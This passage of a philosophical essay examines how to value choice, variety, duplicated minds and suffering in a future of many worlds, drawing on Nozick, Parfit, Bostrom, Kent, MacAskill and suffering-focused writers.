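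A count of futures also leaves out how secure the options are. Cote discusses the view, common among republican philosophers, that I am not free if someone else could easily and with impunity stop me from doing what I want, even if they never do. I would then be acting only with their permission. Two worlds can offer the same range of futures although one has a ruler who could take some of them away at any time. Why an option is missing may also matter. If one man can't become a footballer because of his knees and another can't because the law excludes his race, each has lost one career, but only the second has a complaint against the state.

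Adding up everyone's freedoms raises a familiar problem about population size. Suppose a life with 1,000 valuable options takes 50 units of resources and a life with 30 takes 1 unit. A civilisation with 1,000 units can create 20 people with a total of 20,000 options, or 1,000 people with a total of 30,000. Someone who maximises total choice should prefer the larger population, even though each person in it has very little choice. They may also have reason to find the kind of mind that can use the most options per unit of resources and copy it as many times as possible, which would make the future a monoculture even if each copy had many options.

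Finally, people use up options by choosing. Marrying one person means giving up many other possible lives, and so does raising a child or spending ten years learning the cello. A guardian who wanted to keep as many futures open as possible would discourage all three. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a forum post about what an AI could safely maximise, discusses the danger that an AI maximising people's power to affect the future might paralyse them to preserve their potential, or forbid them to go and live alone in the mountains.

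The post's alternative is to maximise the diversity of states in the universe over all time. This would give the AI a reason to allow the hermit's life, since nobody can be sure in advance that it won't be fruitful. But if the AI could predict that the hermit would contribute nothing to diversity, it would no longer have a reason to let him go.

### Too many options

So far we have assumed that an extra option is at worst useless. A 2000 study by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made many people doubt this. They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, sometimes with 24 varieties of jam and sometimes with 6. About 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. But of those who stopped, only 3 per cent bought jam after seeing 24 varieties, compared with 30 per cent after seeing 6.

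Barry Schwartz, another psychologist, built on such findings in *The Paradox of Choice* (2004). He argued that people with many options expect more from what they choose, dwell on what they gave up, and blame themselves when they are disappointed.

The jam result doesn't generalise well. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect close to zero. In some experiments, more options made people less likely to choose or less satisfied, while in others the opposite happened. In a 2015 review, Alexander Chernev and colleagues looked for the conditions that explain the difference. Overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare or the decision is difficult, for example because time is short. It is also more likely when people don't know what they want, and when they have to commit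 to a choice instead of just browsing.

These experiments mostly concern small purchases and measure reactions soon afterwards, so we can't infer much from them about choosing a whole way of life. Still, someone choosing between a million unfamiliar worlds would face nearly all of Chernev's conditions. The worlds would be hard to compare, and she could hardly know what she wants from ways of life she has never seen. We could make her choice easier without closing any worlds, by arranging trial visits or by letting her ask an adviser for a list of ten, which would also give her one more option.

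Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Harmful Options" (2008) explains why an extra option can do harm even if nobody takes it. An ideally rational agent can ignore a bad option without effort, but a real one has to work to evaluate it. As he notes, anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the only legal move were always the winning one. Temptation can do harm too. A video game would probably be less fun if an easy way round every obstacle were always in view, even for players who never took it. Yudkowsky imagines a devil who makes someone miserable only by offering options that the person refuses.

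An option can harm someone who never takes it, which could matter in a future with very powerful technology. Suppose everyone carries a button that gives them permanent bliss and ends all their projects. A novelist might resist it every day for forty years and still write worse books because it was there. But it doesn't follow that anyone else should take the button away. She could be allowed to lock it up herself, which would spare her the temptation and leave the decision to her.

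### Is enough choice enough?

If extra options eventually stop helping, we might aim for enough choice. Raz's requirement of an *adequate* range of options suggests this, since the man in the pit needs more options but a person with five hundred good careers to choose from may not need another. Foster shows that such a view can be consistent. He keeps the axiom that all one-option sets offer equal freedom, but otherwise requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom and that adding the same option to two sets never reverses their ranking. Freedom may then increase with each option up to some number and stay constant after that. His theorem allows any number as the threshold, so we need some other reason to choose one.

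Philosophers who want to keep expanding choice doubt that we can identify the level at which people have enough choice. In 1982, average incomes in northern Europe were 40 to 45 per cent lower than they are now, gay people had far fewer ways to live openly, and working abroad was much harder. Few people today would want to go back, but a comfortable northern European at the time might well have thought that people like her had enough choice. People who say we have now reached the right level may be making the same mistake, especially since new options often reveal goods that nobody had thought of wanting.

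People would also like to be free from many things. Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues asked people at random moments whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if it had no bad consequences. People wanted to skip about 40 per cent of their day. Better technology could give them that time back to use as they like.

Some survey evidence supports this. In 2008, Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found that happiness tends to be higher where people feel more free choice and control over their lives. But feeling in control is different from having many options, and someone who has found the one life they want may feel more in control than someone who is still looking.

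The argument from 1982 shows that people tend to set the threshold too low, but it doesn't show that there is no threshold. Defenders of expansion can accept that further options might be worth little to someone who could already do almost anything. They are mainly arguing about rich countries today. In a future with a million worlds, both sides might agree that one more world would add little to any inhabitant's choice. They might also agree that people who can't read, travel or support themselves have too little choice, however many other worlds exist.

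### The harbour and the pilot

The other way out of the dilemma is to accept that people can have more or less choice but treat choice as a value to honour, not to promote. On this view, nobody has to create a thousand people with 30 options each, because people who will never exist have no decisions to respect.

Suppose a thousand people live on an island that they can leave only by sea. Ines owns the only harbour and wants to close it to have the bay to herself. A second harbour will open in a year. Tomas is the only pilot who can take a ship through the reef, and he wants to retire. Training a replacement would take a year. If either Ines or Tomas gets their way, nobody can leave during that year.

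Someone who maximises choice should treat Ines and Tomas alike. In each case one person loses an option and a thousand keep theirs, so the authorities should force Ines to keep the harbour open and Tomas to keep working. Someone who honours choice can distinguish between them. Ines would be confining the islanders, so stopping her would protect them from interference. Tomas would only stop helping them, and forcing him to work would be conscription, even though it would protect just as much choice.

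This seems right about Ines, but Tomas's case is harder. Suppose the authorities need him for only one more day, and a thousand people will be stuck for a year if he stops now. An absolute ban on forced labour would still protect him, and many of us would find that excessive. Cote adds that absolute rights don't cope well with risk, because their priority over all other considerations can't be extended coherently to uncertain cases without undermining the reasons for that priority. The difficulty is in deciding how likely a violation must be before an action is forbidden. If any chance is enough, almost every action is forbidden. If we permit actions with less than a 1 per cent chance, a hundred independent actions with a 0.9 per cent chance each are all permitted, though together they will probably violate someone's rights.

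Cote therefore prefers to weigh respect for liberty against welfare. We could treat choice the same way and hold, for example, that the authorities may override one person's decision only if this protects more than fifty others from a comparable loss. They could then keep Tomas for a day but not conscript him to help ten people. This rule involves numbers and trade-offs, but it doesn't maximise choice, because a maximiser would conscript him to help two.

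Aiming for a sufficient level of choice gives another answer. If a person who can't leave the island for a year has too little choice, and Tomas still has enough after working one more day, the authorities should keep him for that day. They would not have this reason to keep him if the islanders could also leave by air. But suppose the authorities could keep the route open only by imprisoning him on his ship for life. He would then have too little choice so that a thousand others could have enough. If the aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, the authorities should imprison him, and we are again maximising something, now the number of people who have enough. If each person is instead *entitled* to enough, the authorities may not take it from Tomas to give it to the others.

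The islanders could avoid most of this by offering him a generous salary to stay, or by training a second pilot before he is old enough to retire.

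## Experience and identity

An optimiser who finds choice too hard to count may go back to counting welfare, by adding up how well or badly each experience in a future goes. But in the copied future even the number of experiences is uncertain. If a billion computers run exactly the same happy life, it isn't obvious that there are a billion happy experiences, or that a billion would be much better than one.

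### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains in exactly the same physical state and asks whether there are two experiences that feel exactly alike or one experience with two physical bases. *Duplication* is the view that there are two experiences, and *unification* is the view that there is one. How many experiences there are is a different question from how many people there are, since one person might have the same experience twice.

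Bostrom defends duplication by showing what follows if it is false. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in agony. If unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Likewise, torturing a person would produce no additional pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed in another galaxy. Bostrom thinks our universe is probably infinite, in which case random processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent any experience.

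He has another argument from evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some deceived observers will measure 3.1. We can still trust our reading, because if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But under unification, each exact experience counts only once, however many observers have it, so misleading readings would be as common as accurate ones and ours would not be evidence of the true temperature.

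The only explicit defence of unification that Bostrom found was by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and a surgeon who swaps matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, no step seems to move you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where *you* are, and that throughout the operation there are two brains, each with its own experience.

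Duplication also has a strange consequence for anyone who wants as much good experience as possible. Bostrom describes a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart, leaving two streams of experience where there was one. Bostrom argues that the second stream appears when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could compute something different if its inputs changed. If he is right, a supporter of the total view should want to slice every computer that runs a happy mind into as many insulated layers as will still work, even though the minds would notice no difference.

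He also argues that experience can come in fractions. A computer with slightly unreliable parts might, by luck, go through all the right steps and produce 0.85 of a mind. A pain in that mind would feel exactly as it does in a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. These cases don't refute duplication, but they make it harder to assume that more experience is always better, since the amount can vary without changing how anything feels.

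### Alice many times over

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) asks directly about value. In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and some other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. We can scan their brains and continue their lives as software, each in a rich simulated environment on an isolated computer. All the lives would be equally good. We can run N different people once each, or run the same life of Alice's N times, all at once or one after another.

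Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run together or in sequence. Choosing between N different people and N copies of Alice is harder. Scanning one brain and copying the software would probably cost less than scanning N brains, so if only the number of good lives matters, we should choose the copies of Alice. Kent describes two possible views that oppose this conclusion. *Replication futility* holds that running Alice again adds nothing, while *replication inferiority* holds that N runs of Alice are less valuable than N different lives. A person can accept either view and still believe in duplication, by granting that every Alice has her own experiences but denying that repeating them adds much value.

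Kent finds it hard to avoid the weaker view. If someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, he might be glad, but he would hardly be more grateful to hear that other computers would run exactly the same year. The usual explanation of diminishing value doesn't apply. We enjoy the eleventh orange less than the first because we have eaten ten, but nobody meets the eleventh Alice, and she remembers nothing of the others.

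Kent also mentions fairness. Giving Alice all N lives leaves Bob with none, and this may explain much of our reaction. Bob is already alive and about to die, so he could complain. If a planner creates copies of Chidi where there might have been boatbuilders, no boatbuilder exists to complain. Kent's case is evidence for variety only if we feel the same about people who don't yet exist.

Wei Dai's forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes another case, in which you learn that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, and that 100 computers are running identical copies of it. The operators are short of money, and can either keep one copy for certain or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing everything. Both options save one copy on average, so anyone who simply adds up copies should be indifferent. Dai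 would keep the one copy, and attributes this to an intuition that extra copies add little value.

However, we may dislike the gamble because it will probably end everything. If the computers were running 100 different civilisations, many of us would still want to be sure that one survived. A commenter removes this worry by supposing that somebody else has 50 more copies that will continue whatever happens. The commenter then finds it reasonable to be indifferent between the two options, but still thinks it would be worse to switch off all 100 computers and spend the money on having a good time, even though replication futility implies that nothing would be lost.

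### Slightly different copies

Suppose a life with a welfare of 10 already exists, and a planner can add either an exact copy or a copy in which one shade of red looks very slightly different throughout. The table shows how much value each life would add. The scale of the Saturation View is set so that the first life is worth 10.

| View | First life | Exact copy | Copy with one trivial difference |
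|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication with the total view | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unification with the total view | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Replication futility, as Kent extends it | 10 | 0 | Almost 0 |
| Saturation View | 10 | Almost 10 | Almost 10 |

Unification makes exact copies worthless, but it would still allow something close to a monoculture. An optimiser who accepts it will produce the best life once and then the next best, which will be the same life with a slightly different shade of red. That counts as a new experience and so has its full value. The optimiser would then move on to another shade, and wouldn't create a boatbuilder's life until they ran out of variations on Chidi's that were even slightly better. Unification depends only on whether two experiences are exactly alike, so a large difference adds no more value than a tiny one. In his replies to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill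 says that he tried to base the Saturation View on unification, and that this result is not the kind of variety he was trying to capture.

Kent foresees the same problem with an AI trying to produce as many valuable emulated lives as possible. If its designers tell it only that identical lives have no independent value, it will probably make small, easily made variations on one life. He avoids this by assuming that the value of lives changes smoothly. A pixel flickering once or twice in Alice's visual field barely changes the value of her life. A set of copies with different flickers should therefore be worth almost exactly as much as a set without them, which means that near-copies add almost nothing if exact copies add nothing.

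Applying this requires a measure of how different two lives are, and Kent worries that someone could use it to claim that the members of a group they dislike are all alike and therefore worth less. He thinks it plausible, and perhaps wise, to treat any two people now alive as infinitely different for practical purposes, but he is less confident that this holds for two worker ants. If possible lives vary only within certain limits, a large enough population must contain some that are nearly the same.

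Like Kent's extension of futility, the Saturation View treats exact copies and trivially different ones alike, but it barely discounts either until there are extremely many of them. Someone who shares Kent's lukewarm reaction to the repeated year will think this discount is too small. The view also gives Dai almost no reason to prefer the single copy to the gamble.

### Lives or experiences

How much a copy adds also depends on whether we compare whole lives or parts of lives. Suppose two copies of Chidi live exactly the same life for 60 years, then one emigrates and each lives another 20. Duplication gives 160 years of experience, while unification gives 100 because the first 60 years count only once. But if unification applied only to whole lives, all 160 years would count because the two lives differ. A planner could then create two nearly identical lives and have both count in full by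 changing only the last day of one.

In the Forethought draft, MacAskill considers counting whole lives, counting welfare events such as experiences, or combining events into lives and then lives into a total, with diminishing returns at both stages. He leans towards counting events, because counting whole lives would favour people with unusual lives.

Suppose Oskar, who breeds moths on a remote island and writes songs about them, has a welfare of 8, and Clara, an office clerk, has a welfare of 3. So many people have lived like Clara that each extra unit of welfare in such a life counts for only a tenth of a unit, while Oskar's counts in full. We can give only one of them a warm bath, which would add 1 unit to Oskar's welfare or 2 to Clara's. If we count whole lives, his bath is worth 1 and hers 0.2, so we should give it to Oskar, even though he is already better off and would enjoy it less.

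If we count experiences, the same discount applies to a warm bath whether Clara or Oskar takes it, because it is much the same kind of experience for both. Clara therefore gets the bath. Rarer pleasures, such as a concert of moth songs, might still favour Oskar. The two-stage approach would bring back the original problem, because its second stage again discounts Clara's whole life for being common.

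### What matters in survival

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body and creates two exact replicas elsewhere. He can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet each replica will have his memories, character and plans. Parfit concludes that this psychological continuity, which he calls *relation R*, is what matters in survival, so having two successors is about as good as ordinary survival even if he is neither of them.

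Kent asks whether having two successors is much like having one. Parfit notes that division doubles the years to be lived, but thinks it would be only slightly better than ordinary survival for some people and slightly worse for others. Kent thinks this suggests that Parfit leaned towards replication futility. But Parfit was mainly asking what division is worth to the person who divides. Even if that person had no selfish reason to want a second successor, the successor could have good reason to be glad to exist.

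MacAskill uses relation R for a different purpose, in what he calls a speculative thought. Parfit's version requires a causal link between the earlier and later person. Suppose a teleporter fails to transmit your data and, by chance, a perfect copy of you steps out at the other end. If that person seems to be you, the causal link isn't essential. You would then also be R-related to people just like you in distant parts of the universe. Most of us accept that the value of an episode can depend on what else happens in the same life. If near-copies are to some degree parts of one life, it is less strange that the value of one copy depends on the others.

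The teleporter example won't persuade everyone. Dai points out that we take little comfort in the thought of identical copies of ourselves in other branches of quantum reality or in other possible worlds.

The argument also fits badly with MacAskill's choice of experiences as the unit. Oskar and Clara don't become R-related by enjoying similar baths, since they share no memories or plans. But if we count experiences, the value of Clara's bath depends on how many other people have enjoyed one. Relation R would support diminishing returns among near-identical lives, the version of the view that favours Oskar.

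### If it has all happened before

The average view makes the ancient Egyptians' happiness relevant to whom we should create, and the Saturation View makes the details of their lives relevant too. MacAskill replies that each experience affects only a tiny region of the map, so the Egyptians are relevant only if the lives we could create would closely resemble theirs. In that case, he thinks they *should* be relevant. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to create something new instead. Supporters of the total view won't find this natural, because they consider the next replica as good as the first.

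*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) studies the effect of *background populations*, which exist whatever we choose. These are probably enormous. Even if only mammals have welfare, a deliberately low estimate is that about 660 million billion of them have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct.

Suppose there are 10 billion people with a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, the average view implies that raising the existing people is better, however many new ones we could create. But with a background of 10 trillion animals with a welfare of 0, it implies that creating about 7 billion new people is better than raising the existing ones, as the total view does. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level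 view whose critical level is the background's average welfare. Non-separable theories can therefore behave almost like separable ones.

Their theorems cover theories that look only at welfare levels, but a large background population can also change what the Saturation View recommends. Suppose two kinds of life affect separate points on the map, and the value at each point is x/(x + 1), where x is the welfare there. If a civilisation can create 10 units of welfare in an empty universe, it produces a value of 0.91 by putting them all into one kind and 1.67 by dividing them equally, so it should choose variety. But if distant beings have already created 1,000 units of the first kind and 900 of the second, putting all 10 into the second kind is better than an even split, because it adds about 0.0000122 rather than 0.0000111.

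The civilisation should now create only the second kind. It adds so little to the background that repeating one kind hardly reduces the returns, so it does best by choosing whichever kind offers the most value for its resources. The universe as a whole becomes more balanced, even though the part we can influence becomes a monoculture.

We could avoid this by ignoring everything we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the universe as a whole better. It can also set people who share a theory against each other, because those who live at different times will ignore different things. Someone who values variety has a further reason to hesitate, since a generation that ignores the past may repeat the lives of its ancestors.

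Yudkowsky (2008), in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, thinks we live in a *Big World*, a universe large enough that more or less every possible person exists somewhere. By one estimate he gives, an exact duplicate of you exists within about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres. If so, declining to create someone here deprives nobody of existence, so he would rather focus on giving good lives to the people already here. In a comment below the essay, he adds that we needn't worry as much about creating diversity, because we can rely on other kinds of people existing elsewhere.

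One reader asks how anything could matter if every possible mind exists anyway. Yudkowsky suggests caring about what *proportion* of each person's copies are happy, though he admits this suggestion is confused. Another commenter replies that it would then be most efficient to make happy copies of rare and exotic beings, whose proportions are easiest to change, and to neglect almost everyone who lives here. As with the Saturation View and its background, resources would go to whatever is rare in the universe at large.

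If the universe is infinite and sufficiently varied, every region of MacAskill's map may already be full. A reader of his replies objects that no finite action could then add value. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill accepts that this may be our situation and offers two responses. We could grant that a full map can't be improved, or we could measure intensity with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, so that each new good experience still adds an infinitely small amount. He leans towards the second response, under which our choices would still make a difference, but even the varied and copied futures would differ in value only by an infinitely small amount. The total view faces a similar problem, since adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged.

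People who value variety because it gives them options can ignore all this. A monastery in an unreachable galaxy is not an option for anyone here, no matter how many such monasteries there are.

### The experience machine

So far we have mostly assumed that only experience matters. Robert Nozick challenged this in the same book as his framework for utopia. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. Once inside, you would not remember having plugged in. If only experience matters, you should plug in as long as the machine offers better experiences than your ordinary life. But if contact with reality matters too, a planner can't give Alice or Chidi imaginary friends and assume that nothing is missing.

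Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the case to 79 students, and 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports another study in which 71 per cent did. It points out that a majority preference doesn't prove that reality is valuable. The more convincing argument is that reality's value best explains why so many people care about it, and assessing that argument means considering other explanations.

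One possible explanation for refusing the machine is that people don't accept the terms of the story. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to reject some part of it, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another is *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When they were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. This result is weak evidence about bias, because a hedonist would also prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison.

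The other versions are more informative. When life outside was not described, 46 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Half stayed when they would be rich artists outside. When De Brigard added that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent stayed. If people refused Nozick's offer only because they care about reality, most should have wanted to leave in all these cases. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people already find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

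But the results also count against the view that only experience matters to people. In the version with no description, 54 per cent chose to give up everything familiar for a reality that promised no extra pleasure, which a pure hedonist would have no reason to do. The samples were small. Basil Smith, whose argument *Experience machine experiments* takes up, also suggests that those who stayed may have wanted to keep their existing relationships, which would be a sensible reason rather than a bias.

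Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris. In an early version of the experiment, 45 of 93 students thought Boris should connect to a machine. When he had unknowingly spent half his life in one already, so that neither choice was the status quo, 75 of 124 thought he should connect. Weijers concludes that the least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter. In this early version Boris still made his own decisions inside the machine, so the answers concern the value of reality, and we can learn little from them about the value of choice.

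Nozick's two versions of the experience machine differ in whether the user can keep choosing. In the 1974 version, the user came out every two years to choose the next set of experiences, while in the 1989 version the user connected for life. Someone who values the capacity for choice could accept the first machine and object to the second, even if life inside them felt exactly the same.

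## Suffering in a future of many worlds

Nozick's machine gives its users only the experiences they asked for. A future with millions of separate worlds would not guarantee this, and some people want as many worlds as possible. *Rational Utopia*, a forum post, recommends that a civilisation with almost unlimited computing power build something close to a multiverse, with instant and free switching between worlds. Its author doubts that anyone could get a single utopia right on the first attempt, and thinks people could leave any world that started to go wrong.

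A commenter replied that building every possible universe would deliberately create one of the biggest possible *s-risks*, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, because there are almost certainly far more ways for a universe to be terrible than good. The author answered that they didn't want anyone to create terrible worlds on purpose, but expected them to arise by accident and saw instant switching between worlds as the best protection. Switching would protect an adult who knows about the other worlds, but not a newborn, a deer or a simulated character who has never heard of them.

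Most defenders of a plural future want only the worlds that people choose to found. Suppose each of these worlds has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of becoming terrible. Among 1,000 worlds, the chance that at least one is terrible is about 63 per cent, and among 10,000 it is almost certain. But a single world with the same total population and the same chance of failure would have the same expected suffering, since everybody would be in it if it failed. Dividing the future into more worlds therefore makes it more likely that someone suffers terribly and less likely that everyone does. Someone who adds up suffering has no reason to prefer either arrangement, but someone who thinks that one terrible world would make the whole future unacceptable should prefer fewer worlds.

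The number of worlds may also affect how they treat each other. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding asks whether more or fewer advanced civilisations would better reduce suffering, but leaves the question open. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, accepts that planners should take s-risks seriously but finds Torres's Hobbesian picture of life in space unpersuasive.

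Worlds could contain great suffering even without war or cruelty. Tomasik (2011) points out in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that people who get exactly the future they want might still fill new planets with wild animals, or run simulations whose characters can feel pain.

### What could make up for a terrible world

*Suffering-focused* views give the reduction of suffering priority over other aims. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, devotes a chapter to the claim that it is wrong to create happiness if doing so causes suffering. *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* sets out the principle he favours, that we should prioritise the interests of those who are or will be in extreme suffering.

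If 999 worlds are splendid and one is terrible, the pleasures in the splendid worlds don't reduce the pain of people in the terrible one, however varied those pleasures are. Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain.

Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, add that relieving a famine is urgent in a way that giving contented people more pleasure is not. A person in agony has a complaint, but nobody is worse off if a happy person never exists, so Knutsson and Vinding see nothing wrong with leaving space empty. Supporters of the total view can answer that people who never exist can't complain, so the absence of complaints doesn't show that nothing valuable is missing.

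*The Compensation Question*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, collects cases that test whether any amount of happiness could compensate for suffering. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a dark, filthy room, and some citizens walk away. Tomasik argues in *Omelas and Space Colonization* that Omelas is much better than almost any future we can expect, so people who reject it should also reconsider their support for settling space.

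The comparison isn't exact, because the citizens of Omelas get their happiness from the child's misery, whereas the good worlds in a plural future might gain nothing from the terrible one and might be trying to stop it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld gives a case without this exploitation. We can spend our resources either on anaesthesia for surgical patients or on a drug that gives happy people extra pleasure as intense as the pain the patients would otherwise feel. Many of us would choose the anaesthesia. This suggests that suffering matters more than equal happiness, unless we are just failing to imagine a pleasure that intense. The case leaves open whether enough happiness could outweigh the suffering.

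### One terrible world in a thousand

How much more suffering matters can decide whether a plural future is good at all. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds of equal size, 999 with 1 unit of happiness each and one with 1 unit of suffering. If suffering weighs k times as much as happiness, the total is

V = 999 − k,

which is positive only while k is below 999. That seems to leave plenty of room, but the worst suffering may be much more intense than ordinary happiness. If a share f of the worlds are terrible, and each contains d times as much suffering as a good world contains happiness, then k has to be below (1 − f)/(df).

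| Share of worlds that are terrible | Suffering in each, relative to the happiness in a good world | The total is positive if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times as great | About 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times as great | About 10,000 |

Close to the threshold, a small disagreement about k can lead to opposite conclusions about how many worlds there should be. In the original example, someone who sets k at 900 will want as many worlds as possible, because each further thousand adds 99 to the total, while someone who sets it at 1,100 will want none, because each further thousand subtracts 101.

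A future with a positive total can still contain a vast amount of suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* counts the creation of 10²⁵ unhappy beings as an s-risk even in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but that is still more than a million billion unhappy beings for every person now alive.

If extreme suffering has *lexical* priority, any amount of it outweighs any amount of happiness, so no finite weight k can represent it. The *Asymmetry* has a similar effect. It holds that creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is good only through its effects on others. The 999 happy worlds then add nothing, and the total is −k. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* discusses the Asymmetry only very briefly.

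Premises that look more modest can also lead to lexical priority, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's paper "The Weight of Suffering". The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are barely worth *not* living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen adds some structural assumptions and derives a stronger version of the first premise: a single sufficiently terrible life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

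For any number of happy worlds, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them all, and one terrible life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together. So the terrible life outweighs the happy worlds too. This step relies on separability, because it assumes that the happy worlds don't affect which of the bad additions is worse. Supporters of the total view can deny that one terrible life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, since enough slightly bad lives have a lower total than any given number of tortured ones. Others might claim only that happiness can outweigh a few terrible lives but not, say, 10 billion. A future with millions of worlds could easily exceed that number.

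Lexical priority also has a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If one terrible life outweighs any amount of happiness, it is hard to see why a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a life doesn't as well. That would count against creating any new world, since each carries some chance of such a life, but it would count against having a child for the same reason.

### Minimising without maximising

Someone who only wants to minimise suffering is still an optimiser, and by their measure the best future is an empty one. They would value variety and the capacity for choice only for their effects on suffering.

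Thomas Hurka objects that, on this view, it would be better to create nothing than to create billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. Critics also say that the view would permit someone to kill everybody painlessly. Knutsson and Vinding reply that nobody can create populations like Hurka's in practice, and that the total view has worse implications, such as killing everyone painfully to make room for happier beings. That is a fair reply to supporters of the total view, but it won't persuade defenders of the open future, who can object to both killings because the victims want to go on living.

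Adding up suffering causes problems even for people who care only about suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* discusses a choice between a "near-perfect paradise", where a vast number of extremely happy people each have one slight trouble, and a much smaller population whose lives are all hellish. If the paradise contains 10 trillion troubles of 1 unit each, and the hell contains a million lives with a million units each, the hell has only a tenth as much suffering, so comparing totals favours the hell. Vinding avoids this conclusion by holding that a single instance of torture is worse than infinitely many pinpricks. The psychologist Richard Ryder, whom Knutsson and Vinding cite, doesn't add up pain across individuals and gives priority to whoever suffers most. On Ryder's view, however, it is hard to explain why a thousand terrible worlds are worse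 than one.

We can also give suffering great importance without trying to minimise its total. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people. The general can stop them at once but has no idea how this will affect the distant future. A compassionate person would stop them anyway. On this approach, even if the founders of a plural future can't estimate how much suffering it will contain in total, they should care about its victims because indifference would be a serious fault.

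### When suffering saturates

MacAskill thinks negative value is the greatest difficulty for his Saturation View. In the Forethought draft, he considers whether suffering should saturate as happiness does, add up without limit, or saturate at a level much further from zero.

Suppose the disvalue of suffering saturates as the value of happiness does. One kind of agony and one mild pleasure each have their own point on the map, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1) for both. The first unit of agony subtracts 0.5 from the value of the future, but once there are 1,000 units, the next subtracts only about 0.000001. Any finite amount of further agony of that kind subtracts less than 1/1,001 in total, because the limit is 1 and the first 1,000 units have already subtracted 1,000/1,001. A pleasure of 0.001 units, at a point where there was none before, adds exactly 1/1,001. It would therefore be worth creating any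 finite amount of further agony of that kind to bring about one faint new pleasure.

MacAskill calls this the *cheap suffering* problem. The new victims hurt as much as the earlier ones did, and relieving their pain is just as important after we learn that others have felt the same.

He replies that any view with a limit on badness faces something similar if we maximise expected value. Imagine that the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already. You can press a button that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, these views imply that you should press it.

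MacAskill would make such cases rare by setting the limit extremely high, so that further suffering counts for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. This may be enough for a future of ordinary human societies. It is less reassuring about a digital world that runs the same torment trillions of times, which is one of the outcomes people worried about s-risks most want to prevent.

Letting suffering add up without limit solves that problem but creates others. In the nine-cell model, every future is worth less than 9. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10 trillion units of suffering subtracts 10, so even the best future couldn't make up for it. Tiny chances of vast suffering would dominate every decision, and so would vast numbers of slightly bad lives. MacAskill points out that a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss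 with an unimaginably small chance of enough barely bad lives.

Under the remaining option, the worst possible future might have a value of −90 and the best a value of 9. If suffering subtracts at least 10 from a future's value, no amount or variety of happiness could make that future good overall. This is a mild form of what suffering-focused writers believe, and MacAskill isn't sure whether it counts for or against this option. Additional suffering would still subtract little value near the lower limit.

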